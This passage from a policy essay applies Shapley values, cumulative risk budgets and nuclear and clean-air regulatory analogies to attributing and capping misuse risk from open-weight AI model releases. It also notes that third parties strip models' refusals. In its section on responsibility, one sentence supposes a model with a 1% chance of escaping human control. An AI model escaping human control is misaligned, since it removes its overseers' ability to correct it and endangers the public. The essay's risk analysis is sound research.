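Here $\pi$ is one possible order of the releases, $P_i^\pi$ is the set of releases before release $i$ in that order, and $n!$ is the number of possible orders, which is 120 for five releases.

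Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016) relate the Shapley value to two simpler measures in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*. Removal attribution in effect assumes that each contributor came last, while measuring each one alone assumes that it came first. The Shapley value includes both cases and every position in between.

Shapley's argument for the rule was that no other rule has a short list of properties that seem fair. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives his original three axioms, which authors now usually state as four:

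- The shares add up to the whole, $v$ of all the releases together (efficiency).
- Two releases that add the same amount to every set of the others have equal shares (symmetry).
- A release that adds nothing to any set has a share of zero (the null-player axiom).
- If the total is the sum of two kinds of harm, such as fraud and hacking, each release's share is the sum of its shares in the two (additivity).

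Order-of-release attribution breaks the symmetry axiom, because it assigns different amounts of risk to two identical models published a month apart. Removal attribution breaks the efficiency axiom, because it left 4 units of risk unassigned. Additivity has less to do with fairness than the other axioms, but it lets an assessor divide fraud risk and hacking risk separately and then add the results.

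### The airport game

When criminals always pick the most dangerous model, $v(S)$ is the highest level of risk in the set. Economists have studied the same situation at airports, where a runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves all the smaller ones. The airport pays for the longest runway anyone needs, and the airlines have to agree on how to split the cost. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, found that the Shapley value is easy to calculate in such cases. It also matches a rule that others had already proposed for landing charges, in which the aircraft that need a given stretch of runway share its cost equally.

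Applied to the releases, the rule works one unit of risk at a time. All five models reach the first unit, so each developer takes a fifth of it. Four models reach the second unit, three the third and two the fourth. Only E's model reaches the fifth. E's share is therefore

$$\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{2}+1 \approx 2.28$$

In general, if the releases in order of danger would allow risks of $c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots \le c_n$ on their own, and $c_0 = 0$, the share of release $k$ is

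$$\phi_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{c_j - c_{j-1}}{n-j+1}$$

This gives the same answer as averaging over all 120 orders. In any order, the first model that can reach a given unit of risk adds it, and every model that can reach it is equally likely to come first.

| Release | Risk it would allow alone | Order-of-release attribution | Removal attribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
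| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.78 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.28 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.28 |
| Total | – | 5 | 1 | 5 |

E's share is more than twice its step, because its model could also have caused the harm that the earlier models made possible. A's share is only a fifth of its step, because four later models can do everything A's can. *Airport Problems* (2014), a survey of this kind of cost-sharing, says that everyone should pay something and nobody should pay more than they would alone. The Shapley shares in the table meet both conditions, while removal attribution fails the first.

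The shares change whenever somebody publishes another model. E's release reduced D's share from 2.08 to 1.28, although D itself had not changed. E's share consists of the 1 unit it added to the total and 1.28 units previously assigned to the other four releases. A regulator that had already fined developers in proportion to their shares would owe partial refunds for those four releases.

These shares divide all 5 units above the fixed-date baseline, including risk that closed models would have created anyway. To divide only cumulative open-weight risk, the assessor uses the no-open-release baseline of 2 units. A set of releases then counts only for the amount by which its strongest model exceeds 2 units.

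| Release | Order-of-release attribution | Removal attribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1.83 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A and B are now assigned none of the risk, because criminals could do as much today with closed models and other tools. A and B may still have added risk at publication, before closed models caught up. E's share of the total rises from 46% to 61%, because the new baseline removes the lower units, which were split between E and others, and leaves the top one, which is assigned entirely to E.

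### Models with different strengths

The airport formula fails when models are more dangerous together than the most dangerous one is alone. The Shapley value still applies, but the assessor has to know $v$ for combinations of models. In the earlier example of a model that plans frauds and another that writes the software for them, each alone raised risk by 1 unit and the two together raised it by 3. Order-of-release attribution assigns 1 unit to the model released first and 2 to the other. Removal attribution assigns 2 to each, for a total of 4, although the two together raised risk by only 3. The Shapley value assigns 1.5 units to each.

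Suppose that in the main example, using C's and E's models together adds 2 more units, for a total of 7. Because the Shapley value is additive, the assessor can treat the 2 units as a separate game in which only C and E matter, and give each of them 1. C's share rises from 0.78 to 1.78 and E's from 2.28 to 3.28, and the other shares stay the same. Order-of-release attribution would assign both extra units to E, because C's model was already public.

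Models can also differ in which attacks they make possible. *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues, 2018) gives an example about algorithms and problems that applies equally well to models and attacks. One model enables attacks X and Y, a second only X, a third only Y and a fourth only Z. If each possible attack adds 1 unit of risk, the total is 3. Removal attribution assigns 1 unit to the fourth model and none to the others, because any two of the first three still enable both X and Y. The Shapley values are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

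Removal attribution has the same weakness on real data. Fréchette and colleagues compared the rules using the 2014 SAT competition, in which programs try to solve hard logic problems. In one part, with 33 programs and 300 problems, most programs contributed nothing by the removal measure because another program could always solve the same problems at least as fast. SparrowToRiss had the highest Shapley value. At least one other program could solve each problem it solved, but for many of those problems, few others could. Open-weight models overlap in a similar way. OpenAI found that gpt-oss performed close to rival open models on most biology tests, so removal attribution would probably assign each of them very little of the risk.

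### The amount of calculation

An exact calculation needs the value of $v$ for every set of releases, and the number of sets doubles with each new release. Five releases form 32 sets, and forty form more than a trillion. *Computing the Relative Value of Spatio-Temporal Data* (2020) valued data from 16 companies, which form 65,536 sets. It calculated the exact shares once and used them to check faster approximations, running each approximation 50 times because the results vary at random.

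Most approximations use sampling. A computer draws random orders, records how much a release adds in each and takes the average. For E, a thousand random orders would usually give an answer within 0.1 of the true 2.28. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) describes a more elaborate method, which calculates the terms for the smallest and largest sets exactly and samples the rest. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many runs.

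The airport game requires no sampling, because its formula uses only one number per release. Fréchette and colleagues show that the calculation also stays fast when there are many tasks and the best program for each task determines the result. An assessor who measured models on many kinds of attack, and assumed that criminals use the best model for each, could therefore divide the risk among hundreds of releases. Estimating $v$ is much harder than calculating the shares from it.

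### Dates, derived models and developers

Kotthoff and colleagues object that averaging over all orders is unfair to older algorithms, because a breakthrough gets little credit once better algorithms exist. When the shares measure harm, the same averaging benefits older releases, because a smaller share means less blame. A's share is only 0.20, even though it added a whole unit of risk when it was released.

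They propose a *temporal Shapley value*, which averages only over the orders that fit the actual release dates. If every release has its own date, only one order fits, and the result is the same as order-of-release attribution. The result can differ when releases coincide. Suppose D and E come out in the same week, after their developers have tested each against A, B and C. The reported steps are 1 for D and 2 for E, which add up to 3, although risk rose by only 2. Averaging over the two possible orders gives D 0.5 and E 1.5, which add up to 2.

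Using the temporal Shapley value instead of the plain one can change the ranking considerably. Kotthoff and colleagues compared versions of Quicksort, a method for sorting lists. The plain Shapley value ranked them exactly by how well they performed alone, with the newest first. The temporal Shapley value gave the most credit to a version from 1961 and put the newest, from 2009, in the middle.

Some models also depend on others. Suppose a developer publishes a model that allows 1 unit of risk, and somebody else removes its refusals and publishes the altered version, which allows 3. The altered version could not exist without the original, so the assessor has to decide what to do about the set that contains only the altered version:

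| Treatment of the impossible set | Original developer's share | Share of whoever altered the model |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine that the altered model exists anyway (risk 3) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Assume that there would be no model at all (risk 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Leave out the order in which the altered model comes first | 1 | 2 |

The original developer's share varies by a factor of four, even though the models and the total risk are the same in every row. Leaving out the impossible order seems the most defensible choice because it doesn't require inventing a history. Kotthoff and colleagues note that their temporal method is a special case of this approach, which Faigle and Kern set out in 1992.

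A government usually regulates companies, not models, so it may want to group releases by developer. Owen's coalitional value does this by averaging only over orders in which each developer's models come one after another. *A note on the Shapley value for airport cost pooling game* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) cites work that applies it to aircraft landing fees.

On the ExploitBench hacking test, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 54. We can use these scores to show the effect of grouping if we assume, only to illustrate the arithmetic, that the points measure risk and that no other open models exist.

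| Rule | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of release | 24 | 8 | 22 | 46 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Shapley, each model separate | 8 | 12 | 34 | 42 |
| Shapley, grouped by developer | 6 | 16 | 32 | 38 |

Grouping the models by company moves 4 points from Z.ai to Moonshot, because two companies then share the first 24 points instead of three models. The shares therefore depend on what the assessor counts as a player, and a developer could exploit this by splitting or merging its releases.

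The players can include others besides developers. *Who's responsible?* (2019), for example, divides the performance of a machine-learning system between its training data and its learning algorithm. In the fraud example, nobody would lose money without the fraudsters. If the assessor includes all of them as a single sixth player, their share is 3.55 of the 5 units, E's share falls from 2.28 to 0.83, and the five developers' combined share is only 1.45. A developer could reasonably ask for this version. But the fraudsters will not take responsibility for their share or follow a release policy, so when regulating developers, it makes sense to divide the whole total among those whose decisions the rule can influence.

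### Shapley values and counterfactuals

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that people trying to measure their impact should use the Shapley value instead of the *counterfactual*, the difference between the world with a person and the world without them. This counterfactual is the same as removal attribution. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so if either had never lived, the world would still have had it. The counterfactual impact of each is therefore zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

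In one example, Sempere imagined ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available, causing 10 million units of harm in total. The first copy does all the damage. Each person's counterfactual harm is zero, because the harm would have happened without them. Under the Shapley value, each is responsible for 1 million units.

He also argued that counterfactuals can lead people to worse decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project that produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. If both support the joint project, each can claim all 15 units, because the project would fail if either withdrew. Both may therefore choose it over a project that produces 10, even though the two separate projects would produce 20 in total. Their Shapley values for the joint project are only 7.5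 each, so comparing Shapley values would lead them to fund the separate projects.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied by changing the same example. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 and can't get it back. Alice can now add 15 units by completing the joint project or 10 by funding her own. If she compares only the Shapley values, 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for her own, she funds her own and leaves the world 5 units worse off. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) quotes this reply at length.

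E faces a similar choice when A to D have already published. Publishing would add 1 unit of risk, but E's Shapley share would be 2.28, which includes 1.28 units that already exist and that E can't prevent. If publishing also brought benefits worth 1.5 units, they would outweigh the risk it adds, but E would hold back if it compared them with its Shapley share.

Ord suggested a compromise in which people treat decisions that others have already made as fixed and use the Shapley value only for decisions not yet made. With open weights, every past release is fixed because nobody can recall a published model. If E is the only developer still deciding, its share is its own step of 1, measured from the rolling baseline. Each later developer can do the same, so the compromise leads back to risk creep.

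Sempere objected that people could exploit a rule that treats commitments as fixed. If Bob knows that Alice will always complete a project he has started, he can commit early to his favourite and pull her money away from better uses. Developers could likewise release their models early so that others have to treat them as part of the background.

Ord is right about single decisions, so a government deciding whether to allow E's release should look at the difference the release would make. Sempere's objection matters more when the government sets a general rule, because many developers have not yet decided on their next models and will respond to the rule. The Shapley value fits best when somebody has to divide an existing total, for example to decide how much each company should pay towards better defences.

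By 2020 Sempere had become more cautious. He distinguished five purposes: coordinating, awarding, punishing, giving incentives, and attributing shares in something many people have contributed to. He warned that the Shapley value serves the social purposes imperfectly. For example, it ignores intentions and effort. A developer who spent months on safeguards gets the same share as one who spent almost no time on them if criminals can remove the safeguards just as easily from both models.

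Sempere also departed from the principle that order should not matter, which he had defended in 2019. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, five people stand on a platform when the weight of four is enough to raise a lift and save a hundred miners. Sempere gives each person a fifth of the credit if they all act at the same time, but he gives a latecomer no credit if four are already acting. The second answer matches order-of-release attribution, and it would excuse any developer who publishes a model no better than one already available.

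Another objection is that most of the sets in the calculation never existed. The five releases form 32 sets, but the world passed through only six of them, from no releases to all five. E's model was never the only one released, and a world where it was may not have been possible, because developers learn from each other's published models. Testers can partly get around this by measuring what volunteers can do with only E's model. But they can't find out how criminals would have behaved, or which defences banks would have built, if E's had been the only open model for the past three years. Removal attribution also relies on imaginary worlds, but for five releases it needs only five, each missing a single model.

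### Uses so far

Nobody appears to have used the Shapley value to divide the risk from actual model releases. Sempere's GPT-2 case is hypothetical. The closest real applications measure progress in algorithms. For example, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used both the plain and the temporal versions of the Shapley value to assess SAT programs from different years.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the risk in a group of interacting AI agents among their individual actions. It defines $v$ as the extra risk that a set of actions creates above a safe baseline, which is close to the definition needed for releases. Researchers can calculate $v$ for many sets of actions if they can replay the system with some actions removed, but they cannot replay the past three years without Llama or DeepSeek.

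*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* divides the change in cyber risk due to AI among four factors in its models of different attacks. None was the main driver overall, and the same factor could be crucial in one kind of attack but insignificant or even helpful to defenders in another. A release's share of the risk could vary just as much between fraud, hacking and biology, so an assessor would have to calculate its share in each area separately before adding the results.

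## How would a cumulative risk budget work?

A *cumulative risk budget* limits total risk, whereas the Shapley value only divides risk that already exists. A regulator chooses a fixed baseline, a unit for measuring risk and a cap on how far risk may rise above the baseline. Each release uses up some of the budget, and a developer may publish a model only if the risk it adds fits within what is left.

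Suppose developers A to E had faced a cap of 3.5 units above the fixed-date baseline, as well as the earlier limit of 1.5 units per release.

| Release | Budget left before | Step | Budget left after | Within 1.5 per release? | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | – | Yes | No |
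| E | 0.5 | 2 | – | No | No |

D's model adds no more risk than A's did, but D can't publish because only half a unit of the budget is left. E's model would now add 2 units instead of 1, because without D's model criminals would go straight from C's model to E's. A developer with a weaker model that added only 0.4 units could still publish.

If $B$ is the cap, $R_0$ the risk at the baseline and $s_k$ the step of release $k$, the rule is

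$$s_k \le B - (R_{k-1} - R_0)$$

The bracket is the amount by which risk has already risen, which a limit on each release ignores.

### Baseline, unit and cap

The baseline date determines how much past risk counts against the budget. If the regulator had started the budget just after B's release, the baseline would have been 2 units higher. The same cap would then have let risk reach 5.5 on the old scale, and all five developers could have published. An early date can be too strict, because past releases may already have exceeded the cap on the day the budget begins. The regulator therefore has to choose the date and the cap together.

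A no-open-release baseline would refill the budget as closed models became riskier, though it might seem fairer because closed models would not use up open developers' allowance. The budget would refill because the baseline rises with the risk from closed models. Suppose all five models are public and closed models alone would allow 2 units of risk. Cumulative open-weight risk is 3 units, which leaves half a unit of the budget. If closed models later allow 4 units, cumulative open-weight risk falls to 1 and the budget has 2.5 units left, although criminals can do just as much with the open models as before.

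A fixed-date baseline avoids this, but closed models then use up some of the same allowance. The regulator could apply the budget to closed models too. Their developers can free up room by adding safeguards or withdrawing a model.

A cumulative risk budget needs a unit that can be added up, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage per year. Points on a hacking test are unsuitable because ten points near the top of the scale can matter far more than ten near the bottom. Measuring expected harm also allows comparison between hazards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies that set separate limits on capabilities, without a common measure of harm, may unintentionally accept much more risk from one hazard than another.

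Expected harm doesn't distinguish frequent small disasters from rare large ones. A 1% annual chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected value as a certain 100 deaths a year. Regulators in other industries usually set several limits, each capping the likelihood of a given number of deaths. An AI budget could likewise cap the chance of an attack that kills more than ten people and set a much lower cap for one that kills more than 1,000. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the UK's National Risk Register classes events with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic.

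How high to set the cap is partly a political question. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of experts in Oxford, notes that society accepts risk from all AI companies together, while most discussion is about individual companies' procedures. It suggests that governments could survey the public or infer what people will tolerate from the risks they already accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives some existing limits for comparison. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For each nuclear plant, British regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

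### A total or a yearly limit?

The regulator could cap the yearly growth in risk instead of the total. With a limit of 1 unit a year, A to E could all publish if their releases were a year apart, but only A could if they all came in the same year. This gives defenders time to adapt. The total stays flat if they remove 1 unit of risk each year, but if they remove only half a unit, it rises by half a unit each year indefinitely.

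A yearly cap has to cover all developers together, or the permitted increase would grow with the number of developers. The regulator could also combine a yearly cap with a total cap, for example 3.5 units in total and no more than 1 in any year. The yearly cap would stop developers from using up the whole budget before anyone had seen how criminals used the first few models.

### One budget or several?

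A single budget for all hazards lets developers use it where they most want to, but it also lets them replace one kind of danger with another. If banks reduced fraud, a developer could use the freed part of the budget to publish a model that helps people make biological weapons. The people protected from fraud might not be the ones exposed to the new danger.

Separate budgets prevent this. The regulator could divide the 3.5 units into 2 for hacking, 1 for fraud and 0.5 for biological weapons, and require each release to fit within all three. A model that added 0.6 units of biological risk and nothing else would fail, even if nobody had used any of the other two budgets.

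Separate budgets also stop a bad estimate for one hazard from distorting the others. Caputo and colleagues think numerical estimates suit hacking relatively well. Organisations already report many cyber incidents, and minor attacks using AI will probably appear before major ones. For hazards that nobody can yet measure this way, they suggest describing a range of scenarios and taking action as more of each scenario comes true. A regulator could use budgets for hacking and fraud, but keep fixed capability limits for biology until estimates of biological risk improve.

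### Who gets to use the allowance?

The table of five releases assumes that the regulator serves developers in the order they apply. This is simple, but it gives them a reason to race for the remaining allowance. The alternatives can produce very different results:

| Rule | Result with a cap of 3.5 units |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | A, B and C publish, and 0.5 units remain |
| Equal shares of 0.7 units, no trading | Nobody can publish, because even A's model needs 1 unit |
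| Equal shares with trading | C could buy 2.3 units from the others and publish |
| Auction | C could publish by buying 3 units, if it outbid the others |

If C published first, its model would use 3 units. A and B could then publish without using any more, because their models can't do anything that C's can't. All 3 units would count against C, even though A and B also needed some of them. The regulator could use the units each release adds to decide whether it fits the budget, and then divide the 3 units among the developers by Shapley value, with 0.33 for A, 0.83 for B and 1.83 for C.

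An auction could raise money for defences, but it would favour the developers who expect to gain most from publishing, which isn't necessarily best for the public. A company that wants publicity might outbid a university whose model helps hospitals protect their networks. Equal shares would require the regulator to know how many developers there will be. If it divides the whole budget among five current developers, a sixth can enter only by buying someone's share.

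### Why the budget doesn't refill when a developer withdraws a model

If C deletes its model from its website, existing copies stay in use and risk stays at 3 units, so the regulator has no reason to give any of the allowance back. An open-weight release therefore uses up its allowance permanently, unlike something revocable such as a fishing permit, whose allowance can be reused when the holder gives it up.

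Better defences can free up part of the budget. Suppose that after C's release, banks and software companies halve the harm criminals can do with any of these models. Risk falls from 3 units to 1.5, which leaves 2 units of the budget. The risk that D and E would each add also falls, to half a unit, so both can publish, bringing total risk to 2.5 units.

The regulator would then have used most of the risk reduction from the defenders' work to allow more releases. It could leave more of it to the public by lowering the cap at the same time. With a new cap of 2 units, D could publish and E could not, and the public would keep two-thirds of the reduction. The regulator should also count only defences that already work, because a promised defence may never arrive.

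Risk can also rise between releases as people find new uses for old models. Suppose it rises by half a unit after A's release and again after B's. When C applies, the recorded steps add up to 2 units, but the true increase is 3. C's model would take risk to 4, over the cap, but a regulator that counted only the recorded steps would put the total at 3 and approve the release. The regulator therefore needs to re-estimate the total periodically as well as add up the steps.

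### How thresholds and tiers could support a budget

Existing proposals for AI risk management mostly concern one model at a time, but parts of them could be used in a cumulative budget. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do. It recommends setting the risk threshold first, then working out how a capability could lead to harm, and then finding the capability level at which the risk would exceed that threshold. Companies can then test for that level, which is easier than estimating the risk every time.

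A regulator could translate the remaining budget into a capability threshold in the same way. Half a unit might correspond to a certain success rate on simulated network attacks. The regulator would have to recalculate this threshold after every important release or change in defences, so developers could not plan years ahead as they can with a fixed threshold.

Many industries use two risk thresholds instead of one. Risk above the higher threshold is unacceptable. Between the two, operators have to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safety measures until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the example, the regulator could set the lower threshold at 2 units. C, whose model takes risk from 2 to 3, would then need extra outside testing and a better plan for helping defenders before it could publish.

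*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises against letting a numerical risk threshold decide a case by itself, because current estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. A firm cap conflicts with this advice. But the paper also points out that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable after they have seen the estimate, and that a limit set in advance can prevent this. Another reason for a firm cap is that a regulator can reverse a wrong decision to stop D a few months later, but it can't undo the release of open weights. Exceptions to the cap should therefore be rare, and the regulator should have to justify them publicly.

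*Risk Tiers* divides systems into categories by expected harm, with safety measures for each. It uses the phrase "risk budget", but for a single system. A company estimates the system's risk, then chooses from a menu of safeguards with known costs and effects until the risk is acceptable. For instance, a $500,000 safeguard might make it 10% harder to get dangerous help from the model. This works poorly for open weights. Caputo and colleagues conclude that if attackers can remove or get around safeguards, some extremely capable systems may be unacceptable whichever safeguards the company chooses.

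Their safety buffer transfers more easily. They recommend leaving a margin that depends on how uncertain the measurement is and how severe the harm could be. Suppose each step measured at 1 unit might be as large as 1.5. If the regulator counted every step at the higher figure, A and B would use 3 units between them and C would have to wait. More accurate tests could make room for C without raising the cap.

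### Limits on changes to nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for limiting both the size of each added risk and the total. It applies when a nuclear plant's operator wants to change the plant's licence, for example to test certain valves less often. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018) uses the estimated frequency of *core damage*, a severe accident that damages the reactor's fuel.

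| Added frequency of core damage per reactor per year | Will the NRC consider the change? |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually, even without a calculation of the plant's total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Not normally |

A change that adds 8 in a million could be acceptable at a plant with a total of 50 in a million, but not at one with a total of 120 in a million. The guide also requires a change to meet similar limits, ten times stricter, for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can get to safety.

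The smallest changes could still cause risk creep. A hundred of them, each adding just under 1 in a million, could together add almost 1 in 10,000. The NRC therefore asks operators to track the combined effect of their changes, including approved ones that they have not yet added to the plant's risk model. If the total appears to be well above 1 in 10,000, the operator should focus on reducing it.

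Operators can propose several changes together, so that reductions in risk offset increases. But the NRC does not let them make a relatively common kind of accident more likely in exchange for better protection against a rare one, such as an earthquake. Separate budgets for hacking, fraud and biology would similarly limit trade-offs between different kinds of risk.

The method works because each plant has one operator, which needs the NRC's permission before it makes the change. The operator also has a detailed model of how failures in the plant could combine to cause an accident, and engineers can use it to calculate both the risk a proposed change would add and the new total. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear risk estimates often rest on records of how frequently components fail, whereas AI developers rely more on expert judgment. If equipment performs worse than expected after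 a change, the operator can repair it.

Open-weight release has little of this. Most developers need nobody's permission to publish, there is no shared model of the total risk, and a developer can't repair copies on other people's computers. A substitute measure would be easier to adopt. The NRC limits the frequency of core damage because it is easier to calculate than the number of cancer deaths that might follow. An AI regulator could similarly limit models' success in realistic simulated attacks, though it would first have to establish how closely that success tracks actual harm.

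The guide limits each plant separately and sets no cap for the whole country. That is reasonable for nuclear plants, since an accident mainly endangers people in the surrounding area. Separate limits alone would not work for AI developers, because their models reach the same criminals. If ten developers each had a budget of 3.5 units, the total risk could rise by 35 units.

Even with decades of operating experience, the NRC treats its limits as approximate and lets operators argue for exceptions. It is stricter when operators approve their own changes, and they must ask it to review any change whose figures exceed the limits. Developers of open-weight models usually approve their own releases, so the stricter rule is the better one for them to follow.

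### Allowances for clean air

The US Clean Air Act comes closer to the budget in the example, because many companies share one allowance. The allowance applies in areas where the air is still cleaner than national standards require. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls these allowances *increments*, which EPA (2007), a proposal for fine particles, defines as the maximum increases in concentration allowed above an area's baseline. For sulphur dioxide, the Act allows the annual average to rise by 2 micrograms per cubic metre in large national parks and by 20 in most other clean areas. New factories and power stations use up the increment, and cuts in emissions can restore some of it.

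The baseline date is a weak point. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), the date for sulphur dioxide differs from area to area. It is the day a company submitted the first complete application after 7 August 1977 for a major new source of pollution in that area. Large sources that companies began building after 6 January 1975 count against the increment regardless of the area's baseline date, but growth in emissions from smaller sources before that date counts as part of the baseline. Stensvaag (2005) calls the way these dates arise random and chaotic. An AI regulator could avoid this by setting one calendar date for everyone.

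Regulators have also rarely measured the baseline. Under the Act, applicants should generally supply a year of continuous air-quality measurements. Industry objected to the cost and delay, and the EPA preferred computer models, but in 1979 a federal court ruled in *Alabama Power v. Costle* that the agency could not dispense with measurements altogether. Stensvaag (2006), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, nevertheless found that regulators seldom recorded an actual baseline concentration. Instead, they calculated how much each new source would add and compared the total of these additions with the increment.

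This is encouraging in one way, because it shows that regulators can run a budget knowing only the increases in risk, not the absolute level. But if nobody checks the summed increases against measured air quality, modelling errors can accumulate unnoticed. Stensvaag concluded that the EPA ran the programme to maximise industrial growth and avoided setting baselines and ceilings or using measurements to check compliance. A regulator of open-weight models would face similar pressure from developers, and its estimates would be less certain than those for air pollution.

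Exemptions for small contributions create another gap. The EPA's 2007 proposal included levels below which the agency would treat a source's effect as insignificant. Stensvaag also describes an EPA manual that excuses an applicant from a projected violation if the applicant would not significantly cause it. A similar exemption for open weights could bring back risk creep. If the regulator treated any step of up to 1 unit as insignificant, D and then E could publish after the budget had run out. Small releases could have a simpler review, but their steps should still count towards the total.

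The Clean Air Act has two large advantages over a budget for open weights. First, concentrations of a pollutant add up, and scientists can predict how smoke from a chimney will spread. Second, companies need a permit before they build, and the owner of an old boiler can dismantle it or accept a permanent ban on using it. Under the Act, a state whose revised plan would make the air worse than the baseline has to show that the change won't break the limit, according to the eCFR. An AI budget could similarly require a government that relaxed the screening of DNA orders to show that the cap still held.

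Each baseline area for air pollution lies within a single state, where regulators have authority over the sources that need permits, but an open-weight model can come from a developer in a country that doesn't recognise the budget. If D is such a developer and publishes anyway, risk rises to 4 units, half a unit over the cap. Under a limit on each release, D's decision would help E, whose step would fall from 2 units to 1 and pass. Under the budget, E would still have to wait until better defences had lowered risk enough for its release to fit under the cap.

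## Is a developer responsible if withholding its model would have changed nothing?

A release that adds no risk uses up none of a cumulative budget. Suppose E's model is already public and a sixth developer, F, has one that is exactly as capable. If F publishes it and somebody uses it for fraud, F can reply that the fraudster would otherwise have used E's. The full argument has five steps:

1. An equally capable model is already public, and nobody can recall it.
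2. Anyone who misuses F's model would otherwise have done the same harm with the existing one.
3. Publishing F's model therefore adds no harm.
4. Nobody is responsible for harm that would have happened without them.
5. F is therefore not responsible for the harm people do with its model.

The second step is a factual claim that is often false, because criminals may not know about the existing model or may gain from using both. The claim is weaker still for harm that doesn't depend on a criminal's choice. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model could double the chance of an escape, even if it has no new capabilities.

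Developers also often claim that their models add little risk rather than none. If F's model lets fraudsters deceive 20 more firms a month, the third step of the argument is false, and F has to argue instead that 20 firms are too few to matter.

The fourth step is a principle about responsibility, and both philosophers and courts have found cases in which it seems wrong.

### Parfit on what people do together

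Suppose two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. The victim would still have died if either man had not fired, so by the fourth step neither is responsible. Derek Parfit used this case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that we should not judge acts only by their separate effects. The two men together killed the victim, and that could make each man's act wrong. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports that, on this view, an act that harms nobody may still be wrong. E and F would likewise share responsibility for fraud that their models together make possible, even if either model alone would have been enough.

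Parfit also argued against ignoring effects because they are spread thinly. In his example, many people can each add a pint of water to a cart, and wounded men in a desert will share the water equally. Each man gets too little from any one pint to notice, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody has a reason to contribute. The same reasoning applies to harm. In a country with a million firms, 20 more deceptions a month raise each firm's risk by only 0.002 percentage points, but 20 firms still lose their money. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agreed with Parfit and raised the same question about Chernobyl and Bhopal, where many people allegedly suffered harm too slight to notice.

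Parfit later withdrew the first argument and kept the second. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life, which neither shot did. Judged by the actual effects of their acts, the two men acted wrongly together but not individually. He also considered a water cart that is already full, where another pint would only make it overflow, so nobody has a reason to add one. If F's model is an exact duplicate, and the second step of the argument holds, publishing it is like adding a pint to the full cart.

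The two men are still blameworthy on Parfit's view, because blame depends on what people had reason to expect. If neither man knew about the other, each expected his shot to kill. If they had agreed to shoot, each had made it more likely that the other would. If each only thought the other would probably shoot, not shooting could not have made things worse and might have saved a life.

The last case applies to developers who justify a release by saying that a competitor is about to publish an equivalent model. Suppose F and a seventh developer, G, each have an unpublished model, and releasing either or both would let fraudsters deceive 100 more firms a month. If F thinks there is a 10% chance that G will withhold its model, F would prevent an average of 10 deceptions a month by withholding its own, and would have to weigh that against the benefits of publishing. If G has already published,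 F would prevent none. The no-difference argument is therefore much stronger when an equivalent model is already public than when a developer only expects one to be.

### Does other people's recklessness excuse one's own?

Some critics reject marginal risk because other people's recklessness does not normally excuse one's own. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, it can't defend itself by pointing to another laboratory that is just as careless. The example is persuasive, but the second laboratory would also fail a marginal test. If the risks are independent, adding it raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%.

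One reply is that harms from several AI developers partly overlap. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of publishing a model that makes a certain attack possible, and that the attack follows 90% of the time if at least one does. The chance of an attack is 72% with one developer, 86% with two and 89% with three. The third developer adds only 3 percentage points, much less than a third of the total.

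But each of the three developers can make the same calculation by assuming the other two will release their models, and together the three releases still produce an 89% chance of an attack. The critics' stronger point is that developers should agree not to create such a risk. The calculation leaves out that possibility because it treats the other developers' decisions as fixed.

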